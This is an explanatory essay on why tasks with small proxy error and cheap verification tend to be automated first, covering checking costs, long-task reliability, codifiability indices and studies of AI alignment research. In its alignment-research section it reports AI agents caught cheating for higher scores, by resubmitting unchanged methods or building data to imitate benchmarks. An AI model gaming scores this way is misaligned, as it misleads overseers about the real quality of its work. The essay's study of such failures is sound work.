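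The theorem also treats the values of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one is good reveals nothing about the others. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. People's preferences have much more structure than that. The theorem also concerns an agent that fully maximises a fixed reward. As Marklund and colleagues acknowledge, developers usually stop training early and then freeze the model, and it is an open question whether such a model behaves like the agent in the theorem.

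Aouad and colleagues describe their model as close to the one by Marklund and colleagues, but find that too much optimisation does little damage. The models differ in how bad they assume outcomes are when feedback doesn't cover them. When a chatbot chooses among replies it would normally give, a reply that the feedback never covered is about average, which is acceptable. An agent that can alter an electricity grid can reach states unlike any that people have lived with, and Marklund and colleagues assume that most of those states are far worse than the present. The case for limiting optimisation applies mainly to agents that can reach such unfamiliar states.

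It is unclear where to set a limit on optimisation. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law: for any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some level of optimisation will do better than the starting point. But the proof gives no way to find that level in practice, and the gain might be tiny. Maier and colleagues want a limit because the point at which optimisation becomes harmful can't be located in advance. If they are right, nobody can know that a particular margin is safe either. There is also no agreed unit for measuring optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for a similar improvement, and warn that a small, well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially.

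Limiting optimisation also has a drawback, which varies with the task. When a sound checker verifies proofs of a correctly stated theorem, a longer search finds more proofs, all of them valid, so stopping early only loses results. For the agent that runs the grid, operators could set a provisional limit, measure outages and near misses independently of the reward, and raise the limit only while those measurements kept improving.

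## Why tasks with small proxy error tend to be automated first

A close proxy can help a machine take over a task both during and after training. During training, a score that is accurate and easy to compute lets developers run many attempts and get a clear signal from each, so the system improves faster. After training, people who can easily check an output can use it without redoing the work. Some tasks have only one of these advantages.

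### Training and deployment

Suppose a test suite takes ten seconds to score a program, and a developer runs it on 1,000 computers. The computers can score 8.64 million attempts a day. A hundred lawyers who each need half an hour to judge a draft contract can score 1,600 in an eight-hour day, so they would need 5,400 working days to match one day of computer scoring. If the lawyers disagree about what makes a good contract, each score also carries less information. Wei gives this combination of volume and signal as the most basic reason checkable tasks are easier to train on. He also thinks speed of iteration explains why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

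In deployment, the time people still have to spend on a task limits how much AI can speed it up. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reasons that if a task takes a person $H$ minutes unaided, and with AI the person spends $P$ minutes giving instructions, $L$ waiting and $V$ checking, the speed-up can't exceed $H/(P+L+V)$. A one-hour task that needs twenty minutes of checking can go at most three times as fast, even if the model never makes a mistake.

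The time needed to check a model's output can keep the overall speed-up far below the model's own speed. *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI evaluation, compares AI models with industry experts on economically valuable tasks. OpenAI said when announcing it that frontier models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than the experts. According to Lijo, the time experts need to review each output limits GPT-5's speed-up to 3.6 times. The evaluation's own estimate, which also counts the time to redo failed work, was 1.12 to 1.39 times. A better model would fail less often and bring the speed-up closer to 3.6 times, but only faster checking could raise that limit.

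A model's output can be easy to check in training but hard to check in deployment, or the reverse. Developers can train a model to read medical scans on old cases in which a biopsy settled the diagnosis, but a doctor with a new patient has no biopsy result yet and may still have to read the scan to check the model's answer. For birthday card pictures, no program can reliably score charm during training, but a customer can quickly see whether a picture will do and, if not, generate another.

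### Small errors in long tasks

Most jobs take many steps, and one bad step can ruin the result. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the simplest model, in which every step succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, and the system never recovers from an error. A task of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability $p^n$, so the probability of success falls to a chosen level $s$ after $\ln s/\ln p$ steps.

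| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Longest task with 50% success | Longest task with 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 68 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 90% | 692 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

Raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long with the same success rate. Proxy error matters most for these last gains in reliability, because training removes only the mistakes that the score penalises. If the score fails to penalise a mistake that the model learns to make on 2% of steps, further training cannot raise reliability above 98%, and a 100-step task will succeed at most about 13% of the time.

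In practice, errors aren't independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. The best of them, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time when it didn't reason before answering. The researchers then edited the models' past answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The larger that share, the more errors the models made later, and larger models had the same problem. Models that reason before answering largely avoided it, and one version of GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

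In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) found a similar decline in nine models, most of them small or old by then. Over long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and models rarely recovered after an error.

It is harder to tell whether the risk of failure rises or falls during real tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a constant failure rate, so doubling a task's length would square the probability of success. He used data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that success fell more slowly with task length than a constant rate predicts.

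However, a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks have a reliability of 99.9% per step and the other half 97%. On average, 48% succeed at 100 steps and 41% at 200. A constant rate would predict 23% at 200 steps, so the risk of failure per step seems to fall as the task goes on, although it is constant within every task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that these explanations can't be told apart using only curves of success against length. Zhao also ran four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking each for a short and a long version of the same task. Accuracy on the steps that both versions shared was lower in the long version every time. A developer who measures reliability on short tasks may therefore overestimate it on long ones.

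This leaves anyone who needs high reliability very uncertain about how long a task AI can handle. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's data about equally well, but the longest task with 99% success is 20 times as long under one as under the other.

The assumption that errors go uncorrected is the easier one to change, because people can add checks along the way. If a check catches nine errors in ten and the system retries those steps, an error rate of 1% per step falls to about 0.1%. Success over 100 steps then rises from 37% to 90%, the same gain as using a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes.

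Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting instead of a check. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked for each move separately, sampled answers until one had $k$ more votes than any other, and discarded answers with warning signs such as bad formatting. If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

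$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p=0.99$, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error, and a lead of four gives 99%. The system finished the puzzle without an error, using fairly small models without extended reasoning.

Voting works only when the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If most samples share a mistake, adding votes makes that mistake more likely to be chosen. The task must also divide into small steps whose answers can be compared. A strategy memo has no such steps, and two good drafts of one may have hardly a sentence in common.

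### When handing work over pays

Whether a given reliability is good enough depends on costs. As a simple rule, automation pays when the costs of running the system, checking its work and suffering the errors that nobody catches add up to less than the cost of having a person do the task. A fuller version also includes repairs and the errors that people make. Let $A$ be the running cost, $V$ the cost of a check, $q$ the system's error rate, $s$ the share of errors the check catches, $R$ the cost of a repair and $c$ the loss from an undetected error. If a person's work costs $H$ and contains an undetected error with probability $q_H$, the condition is

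$$A+V+q\,s\,R+q(1-s)\,c\;<\;H+q_H\,c$$

The following figures are invented. The two tasks are copying a paper form into a database and writing a memo on whether a company should enter a new market.

| Invented figures | Data-entry record | Strategy memo |
|---|---|---|
| Human work | $1.00 | $3,000 |
| Loss from human errors | 1% × $5 = $0.05 | 3% × $100,000 = $3,000 |
| **Human total** | **$1.05** | **$6,000** |
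| Running the AI | $0.01 | $20 |
| Checking | $0.02 | $3,000 |
| AI error rate | 2% | 20% |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 50% |
| Repairs | $0.016 | $300 |
| Loss from undetected errors | $0.02 | $10,000 |
| **AI total** | **$0.07** | **$13,320** |

The AI makes twice as many errors as the clerk but is still by far the better choice, because an automatic comparison with the form catches most of its errors and the rest do little harm. For the memo, the running cost is a trivial part of the $13,320. Nearly all of it comes from a senior colleague's time and the flaws that colleague misses.

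If fewer than about 6% of the AI's memos had serious flaws, the company could use them unchecked and still be better off. But it would first have to establish that the rate is that low. Doing so with 95% confidence takes 49 consecutive memos without a serious flaw, and it may be years before anyone knows whether a memo was flawed. By contrast, the company could compare 1,000 database records with their forms in a few days. Hard-to-check work is therefore both expensive to supervise and hard to prove safe to leave unsupervised.

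Lijo's model of checking gives another reason why checkability matters separately from accuracy. Suppose an existing error takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with if nobody finds it. Checking is then worthwhile as long as the error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that rate, someone who checks the optimal amount responds to a better AI model by checking less, so just as many errors get through. A better AI model makes the work faster but not more accurate until it is good enough to use unchecked. Making errors quicker to find does reduce the number that get through.

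That result assumes people know the error rate. Lijo tested what happens when they don't by giving an AI reviewer a series of financial briefs with nine figures to check in each. When told the error rate was a tenth of its real value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer had the true rate.

The person who decides may also not bear the full loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a worker who chooses between doing a task, delegating it with a check and delegating it without one, while the employer bears costs of its own. In the memo example, suppose an analyst who pays for the work personally would bear only $10,000 of the $100,000 loss. Unchecked AI then costs the analyst $2,020, compared with $3,300 for doing the work by hand and $4,320 for checked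 AI. The company's expected cost from the unchecked memo is $20,020. The paper also shows that a slight change in the AI or in the worker's skill at checking can abruptly end manual work or checking.

Whether a task is automated also depends on the tasks around it. According to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), AI may take over a step that people do better when it lies between steps that AI does well. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of success on each of three consecutive steps. A person working with the AI spends four minutes on each outer step and six on the middle one, which takes five minutes by hand. Allowing for repeats, the best arrangement of separate steps takes 4/0.9 + 5 + 4/0.9, or about 13.9 minutes. If the AI runs all three and a person steps in only at the end, the expected time is 4/0.9³, or about 5.5 minutes. The middle step is automated because of its position in the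 workflow, so its codifiability alone would not have predicted this.

### Two costs and four kinds of work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. They give every task a cost to automate and a cost to verify. For task $i$,

$$c_A(i)=\frac{\mathcal H_i}{K_C(A+K_{IP})},\qquad c_H(i)=w\,\frac{t_{fb}(i)}{S_{nm}}$$

The cost to automate rises with $\mathcal H_i$, the amount of measurement needed to solve the task. This cost falls as computing power $K_C$ grows and as public knowledge $A$ and private knowledge $K_{IP}$ accumulate. The cost to verify rises with the expert's wage $w$ and with $t_{fb}(i)$, the time until the true outcome becomes known, and falls with the expert's experience $S_{nm}$. Computing power can grow very quickly, but experience takes years of practice to build.

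A machine can affordably do a task if $c_A$ is below the human wage, and people can affordably check it if $c_H$ is below the budget for verification. The model calls the shares of tasks that meet these conditions agent measurability, $m_A$, and human measurability, $m_H$. The measurability gap is $m_A-m_H$. Together, the two conditions divide work into four zones:

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
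|---|---|---|
| **Machines can affordably do it** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Machines can't affordably do it** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

A bug fix with thorough tests would be in the Safe Industrial Zone. A haircut, which the customer can judge in a mirror, would be in the Human Artisan Zone. A thirty-year investment plan written by an AI would be in the Runaway Risk Zone, and raising a child is probably in the Pure Tacit Zone.

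The gap alone can mislead, because it can be negative even when many tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone. Suppose 40% of tasks are in the safe zone, 20% in the runaway zone, 25% in the artisan zone and 15% in the tacit zone. Machines can affordably do 60% of tasks and people can affordably check 65%, so the gap is minus 5 points, although a fifth of all tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the danger comes from the size of that zone.

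The formula for verification also combines the work of checking with the wait for an outcome. A venture capital investment may take years to succeed or fail, but the investor does not spend those years checking it. Catalini and colleagues justify the formula by treating the wait as a period of liability, during which someone is responsible for an undiscovered error. That is reasonable for investments, but the formula underestimates the checking needed for tasks like reviewing a huge program, where the verdict may come quickly after weeks of reading.

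The Runaway Risk Zone could hardly exist if developers always needed an easy way to check a system's work in order to train it. Machines must be able to learn some tasks in other ways, such as imitating people, transferring skills from checkable work, or training on old cases whose outcomes are known. Competition can then push companies to use the results unchecked. *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray's MIT Sloan School of Management article about the model, describes companies whose systems produce more code than anyone can audit, and which often ship it anyway. How easily a task can be checked is therefore a better guide to whether companies can automate it safely than to whether they will automate it.

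Catalini and colleagues point to chat, images and short pieces of code as early commercial successes whose outputs people can check in seconds. The pattern fits the deployment link, but they offer this as an interpretation and do not test it against alternatives. Factual answers in a chat can also take much longer to check than to read.

### From stating the steps to checking the result

The idea that machines take over the tasks people can specify is older than machine learning. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. They began with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns according to holes in punched cards. Computers also follow stored instructions, and as the real price of computing fell more than a trillion-fold, employers had a growing incentive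 to replace people in tasks for which someone could write the instructions.

Autor and colleagues tested this with data on tasks in American jobs from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, people did less routine work and more nonroutine analysis and communication. The shift was strongest in industries that adopted computers rapidly. In the 1960s, before most of these industries had computers, it was small and statistically insignificant. The shift also appeared within individual occupations and at every level of education, so a better-educated workforce could not explain most of it.

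"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003) classed driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque as nonroutine tasks, because nobody could write down the rules for them. Machine learning can use examples or a score instead of rules. Developers have both for handwriting, since people can read thousands of cheques and a program can count how often a model disagrees with them, but driving remains hard to score. The two tasks therefore differ a good deal in how easily they can be codified, although they looked equally nonroutine in 2003.

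Catalini and colleagues replace the distinction between routine and nonroutine work with one between measurable and non-measurable work. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects modest productivity gains from AI partly because many hard tasks depend on context and have no objective outcome measure for AI to learn from. Acemoglu disagrees with them about how far automation will go, but they all treat the lack of a measure as an obstacle to it.

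A task can still be automated without a good measure of success if a programmer can state its steps. For example, a program can rebalance a pension fund every quarter by a fixed formula, even if nobody will know for decades whether the formula was wise. Companies can also change a task until a machine can do it. Autor and colleagues mention that cash machines took over much of the work of bank tellers, although the machines could not verify signatures or make polite conversation. Banks automated a version of the job that left out conversation, so they did not need a way to measure its quality.

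### Data from use

A check can turn each piece of work into a lesson for the next. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which producing something also generates data about how to produce it. In the simplest version, the stock of data $D_i$ for task $i$ grows by the amount of the task that people or machines carry out. A machine's productivity at the task is

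$$f_i\,D_i^{\,\eta},\qquad 0<\eta<1$$

where $f_i$ measures how useful the data are and $\eta$ how slowly their value diminishes. If $\eta$ is one half, doubling productivity takes four times as much data. A task with half the $f_i$ of another also needs four times the data to reach the same productivity. Farboodi and colleagues say that easily verified tasks might have a higher $f_i$, because each unit of output adds usable data faster. Proxy error then affects how quickly experience becomes skill, and even a small difference in $f_i$ means a large difference in the data needed.

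In this model, an early lead in automating a task can grow. Where tasks substitute easily for one another, companies put more capital into the tasks machines already do well, which generates more data for those tasks. Data from one task may also speed up progress on others that have no good check of their own. Even when every task is eventually automated, the last ones take a very long time. With a fixed stock of machines, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. If that power were one half, the share would halve only each time the elapsed time quadrupled.

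In the model, all output counts as data, even if nobody learns whether it was good. In reality, a system would learn to make fewer errors from a million database records with corrections, but from a million unexamined strategy memos it would learn to write typical memos. Some tasks also have no useful data to start with, because machines can't do them and nobody records how people do them. Farboodi and colleagues call this a cold start. Companies now try to overcome it by paying experts to produce training data.

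### Other explanations for the same order

Software is a poor test of the theory, even though it seems to confirm it, because software has several advantages at once. Programs come with tests, but they also have huge public archives of examples, need no physical equipment and command high prices. Comparing tasks that have only some of these advantages is a better way to see which ones matter.

Abundant data explains some cases of early automation better than easy checking does. Language models learned to write fluent prose from enormous amounts of text, before anyone had a reliable score for good prose. Formal mathematics supports the checking explanation. There is far less formal proof than ordinary text, and few companies pay for it, but proof checkers are almost exact and AI systems have become very good at producing proofs. Data seems to be enough for a system to imitate its examples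 competently, but it usually needs a score to go beyond them.

Digital access is another explanation for why some tasks are automated first, and it partly overlaps with small proxy error because digital work is easier both to check and to attempt repeatedly. A robot that folds shirts needs time and equipment for every attempt, which would slow training even if proxy error were zero.

Liability affects the decision to automate through the loss from undetected errors. Transcribing a podcast and transcribing a doctor's dictated prescription are nearly the same task with nearly the same proxy, but a wrong word in the prescription could kill someone. If the law required a pharmacist to review every transcript, a better model could not reduce the cost of checking below the cost of that review. The two tasks could then be automated many years apart, even if they were equally easy to codify.

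Commercial value matters because the cost of building a check is mostly fixed. A check that costs $1 million to build works out to ten cents per record for ten million database records, but $1,000 per memo for 1,000 memos. A common task can therefore justify an elaborate check that would never be built for a rare task with the same natural codifiability.

The most serious difficulty for the theory is that laboratories build checks for the tasks they expect to make money from. *GDPval* draws its tasks from economically valuable work and comes with an automated grader. Farboodi and colleagues describe companies that hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to label data, and others that build virtual offices, with an email inbox, a chat account and a web browser, where AI systems can practise white-collar jobs. If laboratories choose valuable tasks and then make them checkable, automated tasks will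 have good checks even though value determined the order of automation. The checks may still be necessary, but they would exist partly because laboratories had decided to automate those tasks. To separate the effect of checkability from that of value, a researcher would have to estimate how much an adequate check would cost for each task before any laboratory had built one, then see whether, among tasks of similar value, those with cheaper checks were automated first.

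## How well codifiability predicts what AI can do

Testing the predicted order of automation requires a measure of codifiability fixed in advance and a later record of what machines did.

The later record can concern capability (whether a system can do a task), use (whether people have it do the task) or job loss (whether fewer people then earn a living from the task). A model might draft sound contracts that no law firm is willing to send out. A firm that does use the model might hire more lawyers, because cheaper contracts bring in more clients. The training argument for the predicted order is about capability, and the deployment argument is about use. Neither implies anything definite about the number of jobs.

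### A feasibility score for 17,951 tasks

The closest thing to an advance measure of codifiability is the RL (reinforcement learning) Feasibility Index by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink. It covers 17,951 task statements from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes 894 occupations. The index uses a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to rate how feasible it would be to build an environment in which an AI system could learn each task.

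The model first gave a zero to any task that needs a physical body, which removed 43.9% of tasks. It then gave each remaining task a whole-number score from 1 to 10 on each of eight dimensions.

| Dimension | What a high score means | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result | 5.2 |
| Simulability | A computer can cheaply reproduce the setting | 5.6 |
| Observability | All the relevant information is in digital form | 5.8 |
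| Variability | One instance of the task is much like the next | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | The task needs few decisions in sequence | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Signals about performance are frequent and specific | 5.9 |
| Tool access | Software can do the task without working through a screen | 6.6 |
| Tangible output | The task leaves a product that someone can grade by itself | 6.6 |

If $\bar S_i$ is the average of the eight scores for task $i$, the index is

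$$RL_i=\frac{\bar S_i-1}{9}\times 100$$

For example, a task with an average of 8.25 gets a score of 7.25/9 × 100, or about 81. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, with more weight on the tasks that O\*NET rates as important.

Data entry keyers scored highest, at 76.1. The rest of the top ten were, in order, proofreaders, payroll clerks, order clerks, statistical assistants, travel agents, tax preparers, credit authorizers, insurance claims clerks and, at 70.2, data warehousing specialists. Forty-seven occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons, housekeeping cleaners and floor sanders, scored zero because all their tasks failed the gate. Mid-level workers had the highest average score of any seniority level, and executives had the lowest.

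Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared their index with the best-known earlier one, by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), which is based on whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Across all occupations, the two have a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Much of that agreement comes from physical work, which scores low on both indices. On tasks that pass the gate, the correlation falls to 0.38, and to −0.10 when the earlier index's labels come from people instead of GPT-4.

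The theories can be tested against each other where they disagree. Power plant operators, air traffic controllers and railroad conductors score high on RL feasibility but low on exposure to language models, because their work involves little text but instruments record the results at once. Musicians, chief executives and microbiologists score low on RL feasibility but high on exposure. So do physicists, editors and authors when physical tasks are left out, since a language model can speed up their work but the results are hard to verify. A third index, by Schaal, scores tasks on tacit knowledge, the amount of available data, how much people's performance varies and how far the brain's methods differ from a neural network's. It ranks management, science and engineering as the most exposed. Evidence that AI had taken over much of the work of executives before that of payroll clerks would favour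 Schaal's index over the RL one.

The index seems to depend little on which model does the scoring. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the scoring with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, the occupation scores of any two of the three models correlated at about 0.97, and the task scores at 0.87 to 0.90. GLM-5.3 gave occupations higher scores, averaging 33 instead of 29. The agreement suggests that the rubric is clear, but it is weak evidence that the scores are correct, since all three models followed the same instructions and probably learned from much the same text.

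Those instructions to the models also included the claim that reinforcement learning works best on tasks with verifiable outcomes and settings that a computer can simulate. The scores therefore apply the theory to each task and are not evidence for it. The index also does not record whether any task has been automated. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink say explicitly that it measures exposure, and they list comparing it with observed automation as a next step.

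Another weakness is that all the dimensions count equally. A task that scored 1 for verification and 10 for everything else would get 87.5 overall, well above the average for data entry keyers, although nobody could tell whether a machine had done it properly. Such tasks are probably rare, because the dimensions mostly rise and fall together (a single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation). Still, the verification score alone would be better for testing codifiability in particular, and the task-level data are public.

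### Progress on work with and without an exact score

Wei's July 2025 list of the properties that make a task easy to train on predicts which kind of task AI should master first, though it gives no numbers. That same month, the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gave the new model's score as 98% and described the test as saturated. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, which the Lean community checked.

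Specialists predicted less accurately when they relied on their sense of what is hard for machines. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, a player has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out how to solve them, while a computer counts every action and records whether the player succeeds. Before the test launched in March 2026, its makers expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it succeeded, and they expected this difference to last. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model matched and surpassed human efficiency about half a year after the launch. The result fits the idea that AI improves quickly at whatever a machine can score.

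But AI has also improved at work that no program can score. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) collected more than 17,000 ratings of AI output on over 3,000 O\*NET tasks that consist at least partly of text. Raters with experience in the job judged whether a manager would accept the work without edits as at least minimally sufficient. For tasks that take a person three to four hours, the success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace held, the average success rate would reach 80% to 95% for most such tasks by 2029.

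These gains are hard to reconcile with the strong claim that AI stalls on tasks without an exact check, but they fit the weaker claim that it improves more slowly on them. The comparison of speeds is also shaky, because a test score that starts near zero has more room to rise, and because the workers' ratings stop before most of the advances of 2026.

Success rates also depend on the standard used. The curves that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all their models, old and new, imply that AI output on a one-hour task would be minimally sufficient about 63% of the time and superior about 28% of the time. Success also varied by field, from 47% for legal tasks to 73% for the text-based tasks of installation and repair workers. Since these tasks and the RL Feasibility Index both come from O\*NET, a researcher could match the two and test whether AI improved faster on tasks with higher verification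 scores. The fairest test would use ratings that workers give after 2026, because the index was already fixed by then.

### Two studies of alignment research

Mathematics and legal work differ in many ways besides how easy they are to check. Two studies from August 2026 allow a closer comparison because both concern alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they picked ten failures with public benchmarks, including deception, leaking private information and giving in to a user's false belief. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour and sent the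 result to a separate program for scoring. The agent could then see how its method ranked and try again.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{new score}-\text{original score}}{\text{perfect score}-\text{original score}}$$

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average would be 0.6, but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by exploiting one flawed test. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

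The agents made progress on all ten failures. In every case, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods also mostly worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents had only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

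Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. On all seven failures the researchers addressed, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is uneven because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so includes some luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. The result does show how much an automatic score helps agents that can make 150 attempts, at about $4 an hour.

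In 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, the monitors caught agents cheating for a higher score, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier result or by building training data to imitate the benchmark. Chen and colleagues excluded those runs.

The other study tested a skill with no such score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined whether models can tell which of two proposals for safety research is better. An AI system wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers graded them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their grades. Nobody knows which projects would have succeeded, so the right answer is whichever proposal an experienced researcher preferred.

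That standard is weak unless the researchers agree, and their initial preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion, and only pairs whose grades differed by at least two points. On the 92 remaining pairs, they estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time.

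The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60% of the 92 pairs. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so this result is only just distinguishable from guessing. The other models scored too close to 50% to be distinguishable.

Some of the models' mistakes came from dwelling on how well a proposal answered its question, which both the models and the human graders were instructed not to do. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. The figure is rough because there were so few pairs, but it suggests that part of the models' weakness comes from how they interpret the task and could be fairly easy to fix.

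A commenter on the LessWrong page for *TASTE* objects that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The commenter correctly estimates that the researchers had ten minutes per proposal, since they spent 90 minutes reading and 60 minutes discussing each batch of fifteen. The models wrote short answers and could not search the web. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, so the test may understate what a model could do with more time and access to sources. The human figure might also rise with more time.

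The studies support the claim about codifiability, but they differ in more than the presence of a score. In one, agents invented methods over many attempts, while in the other, models judged proposals in a single pass. A cleaner experiment would give agents the same kind of work with and without feedback from a score. The agents also may have succeeded more because they could consult the score while working than because of what the model had learned in training. If so, the agent study is evidence that a good check helps during the work itself, even when the model's skills are already fixed.

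Results also depend heavily on how researchers define the skill. *TasteVal* (2026) measures "experimental research taste" against human experts. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that broader analyses of that quality already put AI above an expert baseline. Its own test, in political economy, separates designing a study from choosing a question. The newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Codifiability would predict roughly this split, because a research design has recognised standards that a judge can apply, whereas the worth of a question depends on what people want to know.

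### Cases that strain the claim

Fluent prose and conversation, which models learned by imitation, are the clearest exceptions. Schaal's index handles them better than an index built on verification because it counts abundant data as a separate cause. Next-word prediction does provide an exact score that is easy to compute, so an advocate of codifiability could argue that these tasks are codifiable too. But the same score is available for anything people write down, so nearly all written work would then count as codifiable and the theory would predict little.

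In 2017, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne counted social intelligence among the main obstacles to automation, because computers could not recognise and respond to human emotions in real time. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) cites Schlegel and colleagues (2025), who found that several language models scored 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, against about 56% for people. Nobody can write down full rules for reading emotions, so the result counts against the older theory that machines take over work with explicit rules. It fits Karpathy's version, in which people only have to supply the objective, because a test has an answer key. Negotiating with a real customer has no answer key, and a high test score does not show that AI can do it.

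Physical work is the largest group of exceptions. It is easy to judge whether a plate is clean, yet the job of dishwasher scores zero on the RL Feasibility Index because the index's gate excludes physical work. That is sensible for an index about software, but it means the index cannot show how well codifiability predicts automation across all work. Physical tasks with clear objectives are hard to automate mostly because practice is slow and costly. Where robots can practise enough, a clear objective does seem to help. Broady and colleagues mention a four-legged robot that learned by reinforcement learning to return a badminton shuttlecock.

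An exact check is neither necessary nor sufficient for AI to become competent at a task. But among digital tasks that models can attempt with few resources, AI should tend to improve faster and go further beyond human examples on those with better checks.

### Which tasks get benchmarks

Even that modest claim is hard to test, because most evidence about AI's abilities comes from benchmarks, which people mainly build for tasks that are easy to score. For example, AI might be able to do 60 of 100 checkable tasks and 60 of 100 uncheckable ones. If benchmarks exist for 80% of the checkable tasks and 5% of the uncheckable ones, the published record will contain about 48 successes on checkable tasks and 3 on uncheckable ones. A reader who counted those successes would conclude that AI is far better at checkable tasks, even though it is equally good at both.

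Chen and colleagues state that they chose the ten tasks in their study of alignment failures partly because public benchmarks could measure success. They contrast these tasks with problems that people find hard to supervise. Their results are evidence about measurable failures and were not meant to cover other kinds.

Benchmarks also affect the abilities they measure, because developers work on whatever has a score. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls tasks with a score "number-go-up tasks" and points out that AI laboratories are automating more and more of them in their own research, with help from companies that sell training tasks. frmsaul wants safety researchers to build more benchmarks so that AI improves just as quickly at safety work, while people still decide which numbers are worth raising. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has similarly asked for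 benchmarks on tasks without uniquely verifiable solutions, such as research advice. If these efforts succeed, some tasks that now look uncodifiable will get scores, and any fixed ranking of tasks by codifiability will go out of date. AI may then improve at those tasks, which would support the claim that scores drive progress.

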